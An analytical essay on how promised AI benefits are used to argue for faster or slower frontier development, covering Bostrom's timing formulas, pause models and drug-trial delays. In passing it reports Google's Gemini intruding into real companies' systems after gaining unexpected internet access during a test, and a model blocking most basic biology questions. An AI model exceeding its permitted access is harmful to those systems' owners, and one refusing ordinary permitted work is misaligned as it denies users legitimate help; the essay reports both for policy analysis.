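# How promised benefits of AI are used to argue for faster or slower frontier development

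## What benefit-framed arguments are and what they can do

People on both sides of the debate over how fast companies should build advanced AI often appeal to the same promised benefits, such as cures, economic growth and national strength. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opened his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* with his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He then argued that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models (Amodei, 2026). Within a week Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News that "we should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He added that people expect the industry to succeed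 and to help drive American prosperity.

A benefit-framed argument about AI policy rests mainly on the good that AI would bring. Risk-framed arguments start from the harm it might do. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, made one when he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Rivalry-framed arguments start from what a competitor stands to gain. President Trump made one on 14 September, in a phone call that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang took on stage at a conference. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), Trump said that the pushback against AI served people who did not want to see it happen, and that China could be among them.

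These labels classify arguments by their reasons, but the same kind of reason can support either faster or slower development. For example, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists a risk-based view in favor of speed, that advanced AI would protect humanity from enough other dangers to make the world safer on balance. People also combine different kinds of reasons. A rough way to test whether a conclusion depends on a promised benefit is to remove the benefit and see whether the conclusion still holds. Without the promised cures, Amodei would still have his case for slowing down, because it rests on the danger of losing control of AI systems, but he would lose his reason for not stopping altogether.

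### Four forms of the argument

**Delay means more deaths.** The argument is that when a beneficial technology arrives later, people go without its benefits in the meantime, and some die whom it would have saved. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put this bluntly in a 2023 manifesto: "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the case more carefully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), comparing the building of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. The argument naturally appeals to people who expect to die of something curable and to regulators who fear being blamed for those deaths. Grace noticed that it even appeals to people who worry about AI wiping out humanity, some of whom would hate to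 die just before a very long and happy life became possible. The argument favours speed, but Clark's summary of Bostrom's position in the newsletter *Import AI 445* (2026) leaves room for a slowdown or pause at the very end of the process, with a warning that even this is risky.

**The prize must be won first.** This argument says that AI will bring wealth or power, and that the country or company that gets there first will take most of it. It counts as benefit-framed because it needs a large prize, though it also needs a rival and so borrows from the rivalry-framed arguments. In the call with Huang, Trump described AI as "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and criticised American states that refuse permits for data centres. Huang promised that "everybody wins in the AI race of America", meaning every industry, company and state (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers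 in surprise on-stage call*). Speakers use this argument with legislators, security officials and state governments to argue for faster development. Foreign governments, which the speakers may not mean to address, hear it too and can draw the same conclusion for themselves.

**Care is needed to secure the benefits.** In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that nothing guarantees this outcome. To realise AI's potential, they wrote, society may need the option to buy time. This form of argument suits people who like technology and would dismiss predictions of doom, and governments that want growth but worry about accidents. The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown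 would require, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. The same form of argument can therefore be used to support slower development, or only to support developing the means to slow down later.

Benefit sharing means guaranteeing other states or the public part of AI's gains, sometimes on condition that they accept oversight. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 works in roughly this way. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections, and the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology. For AI, the offer would go mainly to states that have no leading AI company and little reason to obey rules that others write. If it works, its immediate effect is to make these states more willing to accept oversight. Its effect on the speed of development is harder to guess, though a government with a guaranteed share of the gains has a reason to want them soon.

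### Racing, pausing, pacing and oversight

Frontier development is the building of AI models more capable than any that exist. It is the central term in disputes about speed, which often arise because the two sides use words differently. Companies can sell existing models, and hospitals can find new uses for them, while frontier development slows or stops. Amodei relied on this distinction in a talk at Dreamforce, a technology conference, on 15 September. According to 정 (2026), in *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"*, a Korean account of the event, he put the value of AI now in use at only 5 to 10 per cent of its full potential, so its spread through the economy could continue even if frontier development slowed.

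Racing means developing faster and less carefully than one would if no rival were doing the same. For example, two newspapers race when each prints a rumour without checking it because the other might print it first. A company that would move just as quickly without competitors is not racing in this sense.

A pause is a temporary halt to frontier development. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance, without a halt, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so critics who respond as if he had proposed a pause misread him. Grace's older phrase, "slowing down AI", is broader than either term. She includes a general fall in funding, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a halt to particular kinds of system until researchers are strongly confident that they are safe.

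Oversight consists of outside checks on AI developers, such as testing, audits, licences or embedded evaluators. It is like a health inspector checking a restaurant kitchen, except that embedded evaluators stay on site. Amodei likens them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks alongside the staff. Oversight need not slow developers down, much as an hour's inspection doesn't stop a restaurant with a clean kitchen from continuing to cook.

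Huang's remarks that September show how easily these terms are confused. On 14 September, Scribner reported, he advised any AI company that felt out of control to pause its work or slow down. Four days later he advised going as fast as possible and promised that Nvidia would never ship a product before it was ready. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, observed that going fast and never shipping early are two different claims. They also apply to different stages, because a promise about shipping covers release, while frontier development happens before release. Some things have already gone wrong at that earlier stage. Free Press Journal reported Google's confirmation that its Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after unexpectedly gaining internet access. Google added that Gemini stopped each time it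 recognised that the systems were real, but a rule against shipping unsafe products would not have prevented the intrusions.

### How an argument matters without being true or sincere

In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was in fact well ahead, but Kennedy still enlarged its missile force as president. False premises about AI could similarly have consequences, in three main ways.

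Benefit-framed arguments can influence policy by changing what voters want. If enough people come to believe that AI will soon cure cancer, a candidate who proposes to slow it down has to justify that to the families of cancer patients, even if the forecast is shaky. These arguments can also give officials a reason they can defend in public. A minister who blocks a safety rule needs such a reason, and saving lives is a much better one than pleasing an investor. The argument can matter even if the minister never believed it, because it makes an existing preference presentable. Access to officials helps advocates make these arguments. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen, who was a star guest at Schumer's next expert forum on AI. That gave Andreessen a chance to make the argument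 to senators who were considering AI law, though it doesn't show that any senator changed position.

The remaining route, changing what rivals expect, may affect speed the most. *Pacing the Frontier* describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. When the head of the leading chipmaker and the president both publicly reject a slowdown, a foreign laboratory has less reason to hope that others will match its restraint. Announcing a slowdown reassures rivals only if they believe it. Expectations can also change well before conduct does. On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 per cent in a wider slump that The Straits Times attributed to worry about slower spending. No laboratory could have changed its plans much over a weekend, so investors were reacting to words, though one day's share price is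 weak evidence of a lasting effect.

There are reasons to doubt the sincerity of every side. The investor Michael Burry called the companies' slowdown appeals "self-serving" and said that warnings of danger work as hype before a stock-market listing, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Huang has suggested that alarm about AI and cybersecurity helps the security industry find customers, but he also has an interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that frontier development depends on and a slowdown could cost it sales. Governments want growth and military advantage, and campaign groups need donors. These interests are a good reason to look for evidence from sources other than the speaker, but they do not make a claim false. An insincere promise can also have real effects. If Anthropic lets evaluators in to improve its reputation,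 they will see the same training runs as if it had let them in out of fear.

### Soundness, persuasion and effect on conduct

A benefit-framed argument can be judged on whether it is sound, whether it persuades people, and whether it changes what developers do. These questions are better asked separately, because commentators often treat a popular argument as a strong one, or a public promise as a change of course.

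An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Testing the claim that delaying AI leads to preventable deaths requires estimates of how many deaths a year more capable AI could prevent, how much of the wait for a new drug is spent in the laboratory and how much in clinical trials, and how much danger a year of extra safety work removes. Mortality figures, the history of drug development and forecasters' track records can inform these estimates, although nobody has data on superintelligence. Data cannot settle whose interests count. Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. In a note at the start of the online text, he says he has set aside the impersonal view, which also counts people who may or may not come to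 exist and so treats human extinction as a far greater loss. A reader who holds the impersonal view could accept every number in the paper and still reject its conclusion.

Showing that an argument persuades people requires different evidence. An opinion poll records what people think, but not what made them think it. To test that, researchers can randomly assign people to read about cures, dangers or nothing relevant, and then ask everyone the same question about policy. The difference between the groups' answers is a framing effect, a change in stated opinion caused by which considerations a message stresses. It is more convincing evidence of persuasion if it lasts until a second interview some weeks later, and if it appears when people read both messages at once, as they do in a real campaign. Senators and ministers are too few and too guarded to study this way, so the evidence about them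 is indirect and comes from drafts of bills, the wording of speeches and interviews after the event.

Whether developers act differently is the hardest thing to establish. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. These endorsements are remarkable as public statements, but a change in conduct would show up in the size and timing of training runs, spending on chips, the share of staff who work on safety, the weeks of testing before a release, and whether outside evaluators get access. *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Huang, on the same stage as Amodei, told the Dreamforce audience that the industry needs no new laws or regulations. Without laws, much of the information about developers' conduct stays with the companies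 unless they choose to publish it.

Older technologies suggest that even a strong case for speed can fail to change what people do. Grace cites the American drug regulator's ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium. The ban lasted from the 1970s into the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. A vaccine would not have saved all of them, and some of the caution may have been justified, but the argument that delay meant more deaths was available throughout and did not end the ban sooner. Penicillin was delayed without anyone having to argue for delay. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, and by Grace's account nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing some 300,000 Americans a year around 1930.

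The same caution applies to a slowdown. If the laboratories release fewer models in the year after Amodei's essay, the essay may be the cause, or they may have run short of chips, money or customers. Burry has already suggested that talk of restraint could hide growth that was slowing anyway. To attribute the slowdown to the essay's argument, one would need to find companies holding back models they could have afforded to train and sell. Evaluators with access to the training plans are better placed to find this than outsiders counting releases.

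## The argument that delay costs lives

Advocates of speed usually make this argument in a sentence or two, as Marc Andreessen did in his manifesto. AI executives often base it on the promise of a cure for cancer, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. The short version leaves out the chance that superintelligence itself kills people, and how much safer it might become if its developers took longer. Bostrom assigned numbers to both in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the results favour haste less than his opening calculation suggests.

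### Launching now or never

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. Superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them and even reverse ageing, so a world that decides against building it is choosing to let those deaths continue. For this reason, Bostrom rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, in which a player who puts the gun down is perfectly safe. He compares it instead to surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient may live for some months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation itself carries a much higher risk of death, but success brings many years of better health. The decision to operate depends on the odds, and the timing depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

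The simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. People alive now have about 40 years left on average: life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant rate a person lives another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

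(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

In an online exchange about the paper, Bostrom replied that this figure shows only that life expectancy is higher below that level of risk, on the stated assumptions. Readers can easily mistake it for a risk worth running. The figure depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to just 60, the same inequality would put the limit at 33 per cent. The comparison also leaves out launching later and more safely, which is what most people who want to slow down are asking for.

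### How long to wait

To find the best launch date, let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. The risk that a launch today would kill everyone is P₀. Safety research lowers this risk at a rate k, so after t years it is

P = P₀·exp(−kt)

Now consider what waiting a little longer does to the average person's expected years of life, measured per year of waiting. Safety research cuts the risk by kP, and each person who survives the launch can expect 1/m₁ further years, so the gain in safety is worth kP/m₁ years. The person also gets to live through the wait, which adds one year. Against this, the person may die before the launch, with probability m₀, and so lose the (1 − P)/m₁ years that it would have brought on average. At the best moment to launch, the gains and the loss are equal:

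kP/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − P)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and collecting the terms in P gives the rule:

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

Developers should wait while the risk is above this threshold and launch when it falls to it. In Appendix A Bostrom gets the same result by writing out total expected life-years as a function of the launch date and setting the derivative to zero. He calls the rate of safety progress r instead of k, and solves for the date:

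t = (1/k)·ln[P₀(k + m₀)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, today's risk is already at or below the threshold, so it is best not to wait. If k is zero, waiting does not reduce the risk, and the threshold becomes 1 − m₁/m₀, the 97 per cent from the simple calculation.

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and a starting risk of 50 per cent, the launch date depends on k. If safety progress is slow, at k = 0.01 a year, the threshold is 69 per cent. The starting risk is already below that, so the rule is to launch at once. At k = 0.1 the threshold is 19 per cent, and the risk takes about 9.5 years to fall that far. At k = 0.5 the threshold is only 4.6 per cent, but the risk falls fast enough to reach it in about 4.8 years.

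Both very slow and very fast safety progress therefore favour an early launch. At k = 0.01, waiting a year lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, while one person in forty dies. At k = 0.5, the risk falls by almost two fifths in the first year, and after five years there is little left to remove. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the longest optimal wait is about 9.6 years, when k is around 0.08.

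In the middle case, waiting 9.5 years raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 900, but about a fifth of the people alive today die during the wait, and everyone else then faces a 19 per cent chance of annihilation. The rule maximises average life expectancy even when that means a large chance of losing everyone.

The death rate of 1/40 is also too high for short waits. Among 8 billion people it would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. A constant rate gets the average lifespan right but puts too many of the deaths early, because the actual death rate is low for the young and climbs with age. If the risk from AI is 50 per cent, a year's wait is worthwhile at Bostrom's death rate only if it cuts that risk by about 1.2 percentage points, but at the actual rate a cut of about 0.3 points is enough. Using the actual rate would lengthen the 9.5-year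 wait towards 20 years, though not all the way, since the people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age.

### Discounting, quality of life and the worst off

Much of the prize in these calculations lies centuries away. People who care less about the distant future have less reason to hurry towards it, and Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate, ρ, which lowers the threshold to (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀ + ρ). He then lets life after launch be better as well as longer. For the three cases above, the formulas in his appendices give these waits:

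| Safety progress (k, per year) | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 29 years | none |
| 0.1 | 9.5 years | 11.6 years | 6.7 years |
| 0.5 | 4.8 years | 4.9 years | 3.9 years |

When safety progress is slow, applying an ordinary discount rate changes the recommendation from launching immediately to waiting 29 years, and doubling the quality of life after launch changes it back. The recommendation changes much less when safety progress is faster. Improving life after launch also has a limited effect, because people benefit only if they survive the launch. With k = 0.1 and the same discount rate, the recommended wait would still be 3.4 years even if life after launch were infinitely good.

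Risk aversion is a reason to wait longer. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, which suggests that they value the next ten years more than ten years in the distant future. Accounting for this makes most of the waits longer, though not dramatically.

Giving extra weight to the interests of the worst off favors an earlier launch. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a bad launch, and many of them will not live long enough to see a safer one. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have less time left on average, even though they are younger, because their lives are shorter.

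He considers a "full cup" view of fairness, which would favour a much later launch. On this view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little, so the young have the most at stake and good reason to wait. He rejects it, arguing that late years seem less valuable mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study suggests that very old people want to go on living, but it also found them reluctant to trade the life they had for a better one, and a risky launch is a trade of that kind.

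### Fast development and a late pause

The calculations so far treat safety progress as steady. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to come in a burst once developers have a system capable of full superintelligence and can study it directly, and even use it to help with the research. He imagines some weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and very little after that. A month's pause at the start of this period would improve safety more than a month's delay today.

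He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly, then be ready to pause before putting it into full use. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. If decision-makers can also choose how quickly the system is built, speeding up is often best, partly because the productive period of safety research then starts sooner. His argument thus supports both faster frontier development and a pause before deployment, but people who quote only the first half turn it into an argument against any slowdown.

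In a further model, repeated testing works better than a fixed pause. Developers test the system as safety work proceeds, launching sooner when it passes and later when it fails. The tests are crude and rarely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, but they still improve the expected outcome, provided those in charge are willing to let a failed test delay the launch.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse another when it mattered. Work could move to less scrupulous developers, or into military programmes exempt from the rules. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on safety work, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. However, he puts current leads at only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses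 that are optimal under his model. He adds that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions."

The case for hurrying also weakens if people can live longer some other way. He writes that if it became clear that the death rate from ageing would fall by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safety research to bring the risk close to zero, with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would bring at present rates. Narrower AI systems might produce such a breakthrough.

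### Counting people who do not yet exist

All of these results assume the person-affecting view, which counts human extinction as a loss only to the people who die in it. In a footnote, Bostrom says that his risk figure could also represent the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. A launch certain to kill half of all people and one with a 50% chance of killing everyone therefore count as equally bad. Anyone who cares whether there are later generations will think the second is much worse, because the survivors of the first could rebuild.

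Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays to technology can be worth accepting if they lower the risk of extinction. If civilisation could otherwise flourish for a billion years, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth ten million years of that flourishing. The 62 million deaths in each year of delay still count, but they are few compared with the future lives at stake. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, cites a stronger claim from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives.

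This reasoning applies only to disasters that destroy the long-term future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if AI replaced humanity, intelligence from Earth could still spread across the universe. That would be a catastrophe for the eight billion people alive today but not an astronomical one, so the 2003 argument, read strictly, would not cover it. The objection works only if what the AI systems did would be roughly as valuable as what humans would have done. If they filled the universe with something worthless, the long-term future would be lost even though intelligence had survived.

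Few people hold either view in its pure form. Bostrom has told online critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that he counts it as one view among several in a kind of moral parliament. He also observed that governments spend far more on their living citizens than on distant generations. His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any. The conclusion depends heavily on how someone combines the two views. If future lives number in the quadrillions, they dominate the calculation even when each one gets a thousandth of the weight of a present life. Giving each view a fixed share of the vote prevents this, so the 62 million deaths a year still carry real weight in the decision.

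### Consent and what people want

Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, although a surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate and this operation would be on everyone. He accepts that requiring agreement from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, and asks instead for a solid majority of the world's population. This is a reasonable objection to a few companies deciding alone, but it does not settle how fast development should go. A majority in good health might vote to wait, and an eighty-year-old who would gladly have taken the risk would then die without having consented to the delay.

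Häggström also doubts that people want what the calculations assume. He imagines asking ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and expects that most would find even 1 per cent too high. This is a guess, though a plausible one. Bostrom's paper does allow for people caring about one another. Grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. As Häggström says, this covers only concern for people alive today and leaves out those who want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died.

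His angriest complaint is that the paper invites a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes the bold claim that the world should hurry towards superintelligence and, when challenged, retreats to the modest claim that hurrying follows from a particular moral view. Readers discussing the paper online made the same charge, and expected people to repeat the surgery comparison without its assumptions. Bostrom answered that the title limits the paper to "considerations for existing people", and that philosophers routinely work out what follows from one view at a time. That is a fair defence of the paper, but the abstract's statement that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting" is easy to quote on its own.

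So far this is a worry about how people might use the paper, not evidence that anyone in power has used it. Häggström feared in particular that it would encourage Dario Amodei to press ahead at full speed, but in September Amodei called for slower development.

The argument ought to persuade Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, more easily than most people, because she carries a genetic mutation that greatly raises the risk of several cancers. She wrote in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (June 2026) that surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier, when she was 35. One in four women with her mutation develops breast cancer by 40, and her mother developed it at 45. Amodei, whom she met at 20, was once her mentor. Yet she found herself hoping that GPT-6, then OpenAI's next major model, would disappoint.

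She gives two main reasons. She doubts that more powerful AI will cure cancer soon, and thinks researchers haven't yet made full use of existing systems. She would still cheer for more powerful AI if a cure were its only result, but her deeper objection is that its other effects are arriving faster than institutions can handle. Her example is the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. The company first blocked most basic biology questions for fear of bioweapons, which made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Within days the American government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down.

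Bostrom argues that sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch, but he also notes that what people say they want can differ from their narrow self-interest, because they hold different beliefs about the facts or care about others. Both reasons apply to Pierson, so her essay does not refute his calculation. It does count against speaking for patients as if they all wanted speed, although the view of one AI professor cannot represent all patients either.

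### When a pause makes AI safer

The timing rule depends heavily on k, the rate at which safety research lowers the risk, and Bostrom takes that rate as given in his models. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows how productive safety research will be.

In this model, danger comes both from operating the current AI system and from each step to a more capable one. A pause stops the steps, but the current system remains dangerous throughout. Meanwhile safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger. Let A be the total danger still ahead, m the monthly growth in protection from research, and w the monthly danger from the system that developers keep running. If development later resumes along the same path at the same speed, a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe exactly when

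mA > w

Gan takes the numbers for a worked example from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario covers the 18 months from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts. In it, the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent under a system of government risk limits. Gan treats these limits as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to produce this drop, each month of safety research must remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger. The drop from 75 to 40 per cent is therefore an assumption of the model.

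In the model, the value of a pause changes over time. At the start, the current system is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so mA is about 50 times w. By month 15.9, a pause no longer helps, because the system developers would keep is already dangerous and little time remains for new knowledge to be useful. A year-long pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent.

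This seems to contradict the advice to hurry first and pause late. Gan tests one possible reason, that safety research might work better on stronger systems. Tripling its productivity over the 18 months does not change the best starting date. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless, the best start moves to month 9.2, but starting then only reduces the risk from 30 per cent to 27. A bigger difference is that in most of Bostrom's models AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so developers can safely keep a finished system in the laboratory. In Gan's model, a powerful system is dangerous for as long as developers keep running it. Gemini's intrusions into real companies' systems are a mild example of harm without a launch.

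Bostrom and others worry about an overhang, in which chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause and capabilities leap ahead when it ends. Gan finds that growing computing power can make an early pause safer. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.72 percentage points, because developers return with more computing power and spend less time at the most dangerous levels. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8, because another year with the existing system then adds more risk than the faster passage avoids. The early benefit also assumes that a step to a more capable system is no more dangerous when developers take it quickly. If danger rises more than in proportion to speed, the rush after a pause could add risk, as those worried about an overhang fear.

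Steady slowing is worse than an early pause when safety research achieves nothing. In the same scenario, limiting the computing power for capability research so that development takes 30 months instead of 18 raises the risk by 5.4 points, because developers spend longer at every dangerous level.

A regulator might want to promise both a limit on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year, which is the estimated lead over a rival. At the limit Gan uses, no rule can guarantee both unless safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the example assumes. One simple policy guarantees both if that figure is at least 69 per cent. Developers spend the first year entirely on safety research, then follow the original development path a year late, with all spare computing power still going to safety. At 69 per cent, the policy holds the risk of catastrophe to 8 per cent. Customers lose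 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value in the first two years.

Gan does not count deaths that earlier AI might have prevented, but Bostrom's basic timing rule can account for them. Removing 8.3 per cent of the danger each month corresponds to a k of about 1.03 a year. Under Bostrom's rule, that gives a wait of about 3.4 years if the starting risk is 75 per cent, and about nine months if it is 5 per cent, the low end of the survey medians for AI researchers that Gan cites. So even someone who counts only people alive today, and expects survivors to live for 1,400 years, should accept some delay if safety research is that productive. But nobody has shown that it is, and the 8.3 per cent comes from forecasters' judgement. With a k of 0.01, the same rule favours launching at once despite a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. Gan thinks it would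 help a regulator most to measure how much safety research reduces danger and how well its results carry over to stronger systems.

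## Whether faster frontier development brings the benefits sooner

New technology rarely leads to cures or economic growth within a year, and even the best-known optimistic forecast for AI allows for years of delay. Bostrom's timing rule, however, assumes that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives safely, and advocates of speed often talk as if a more capable model next year would mean cures or growth next year.

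### Amodei's forecast and the bottlenecks he names

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), the head of Anthropic predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He counted those 5 to 10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defined as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He thought such a system could prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, cut cancer by 95 per cent or more and double the human lifespan.

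The prediction depends on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks more talent could raise that rate at least tenfold, because the same few researchers keep making these discoveries and often could have made them years earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. This history gives his view some support, but the tenfold figure is, as he says, a guess.

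Amodei also lists limits on progress that intelligence cannot easily overcome. Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Sometimes the data don't exist, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and governments delay the use of things that already work, and physics limits what is possible at all. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles in time, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with quicker ones on cells. Even so, he doubts that it could deliver a century of progress in a year.

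He is less confident about economic growth, where human institutions matter more. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20 per cent a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 a head would grow to roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is about $13,000, so even his dream scenario would take the full ten years, and slightly longer with population growth.

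It is too early to say whether the forecast has failed, because the period it covers begins when powerful AI arrives, which may not have happened yet. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. But the bottlenecks already exist, and two years of better models have given some idea of which ones AI can ease.

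### Why drug trials stay slow

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. One program made by the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine helped choose the protein to target, and another generated the molecule, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). Insilico has said it took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to naming a drug candidate. Human trials began around the start of 2022. In a mid-stage trial, patients on 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, Insilico Medicine (2026) reported, though the trial had only 71 patients across all its groups.

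On 7 July 2026 Insilico Medicine announced the start of Phase 3, the large final trial. By then testing in people had taken about four and a half years, three times as long as the discovery, and the final trial and the regulators' review were still to come.

Amodei answers that much of the slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work, since it takes many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. In a standard trial, a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks a drug that works very well could be approved in about a year.

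He repeated the one-year figure in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replied that he had confused a drug's chance of success with the time needed to find out whether it succeeds. Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs on an unusually good animal model, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7 per cent of Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8 per cent across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Researchers have to wait until enough patients break a bone, which means following 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. A better drug would speed up the trial only a little, because fractures in the comparison group would still come slowly.

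The COVID vaccines fit both accounts. They worked very well, but their trials also took place during a pandemic, when many unvaccinated volunteers soon caught the disease. Amodei's one year is therefore believable for some infections, and perhaps for cancers where a tumour shrinks within months. It is much harder to believe for ageing because, as Teslo points out, proving that people live longer would mean following large numbers of them for decades. Most of the extra years of life in Bostrom's calculation come from ending ageing.

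Trials could be faster if regulators accepted earlier signs of success, such as denser bones instead of fewer fractures. AI can help find such signs, but persuading regulators to accept bone density took 12 years, mainly because the data were scattered among companies and nobody had much incentive to pay for the work. Teslo also recommends Australia's system, in which most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator has been notified. Industry leaders told her informally that sites there begin dosing patients about twice as fast as in the United States. Neither reform needs a more capable model, and better AI may even depend on them, since current drug-discovery systems learn mostly from data on cells and animals and need more data from people.

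### What a year of delay costs a patient

Suppose a cure needs two years of discovery and eight years of trials. Halving the discovery time would bring the cure one year sooner, while halving the trial time would bring it four years sooner. Even instant discovery would save only two years, so a government that wants this cure soon should start by shortening the trials.

It doesn't follow that delaying AI would cost patients little. Let D be the years of discovery that researchers need without a new model, and suppose the model makes them s times faster. If it arrives on time, discovery takes D/s years. If it arrives d years late and they keep working in the meantime, discovery takes d + (D − d)/s. The delay therefore costs

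d(1 − 1/s) years

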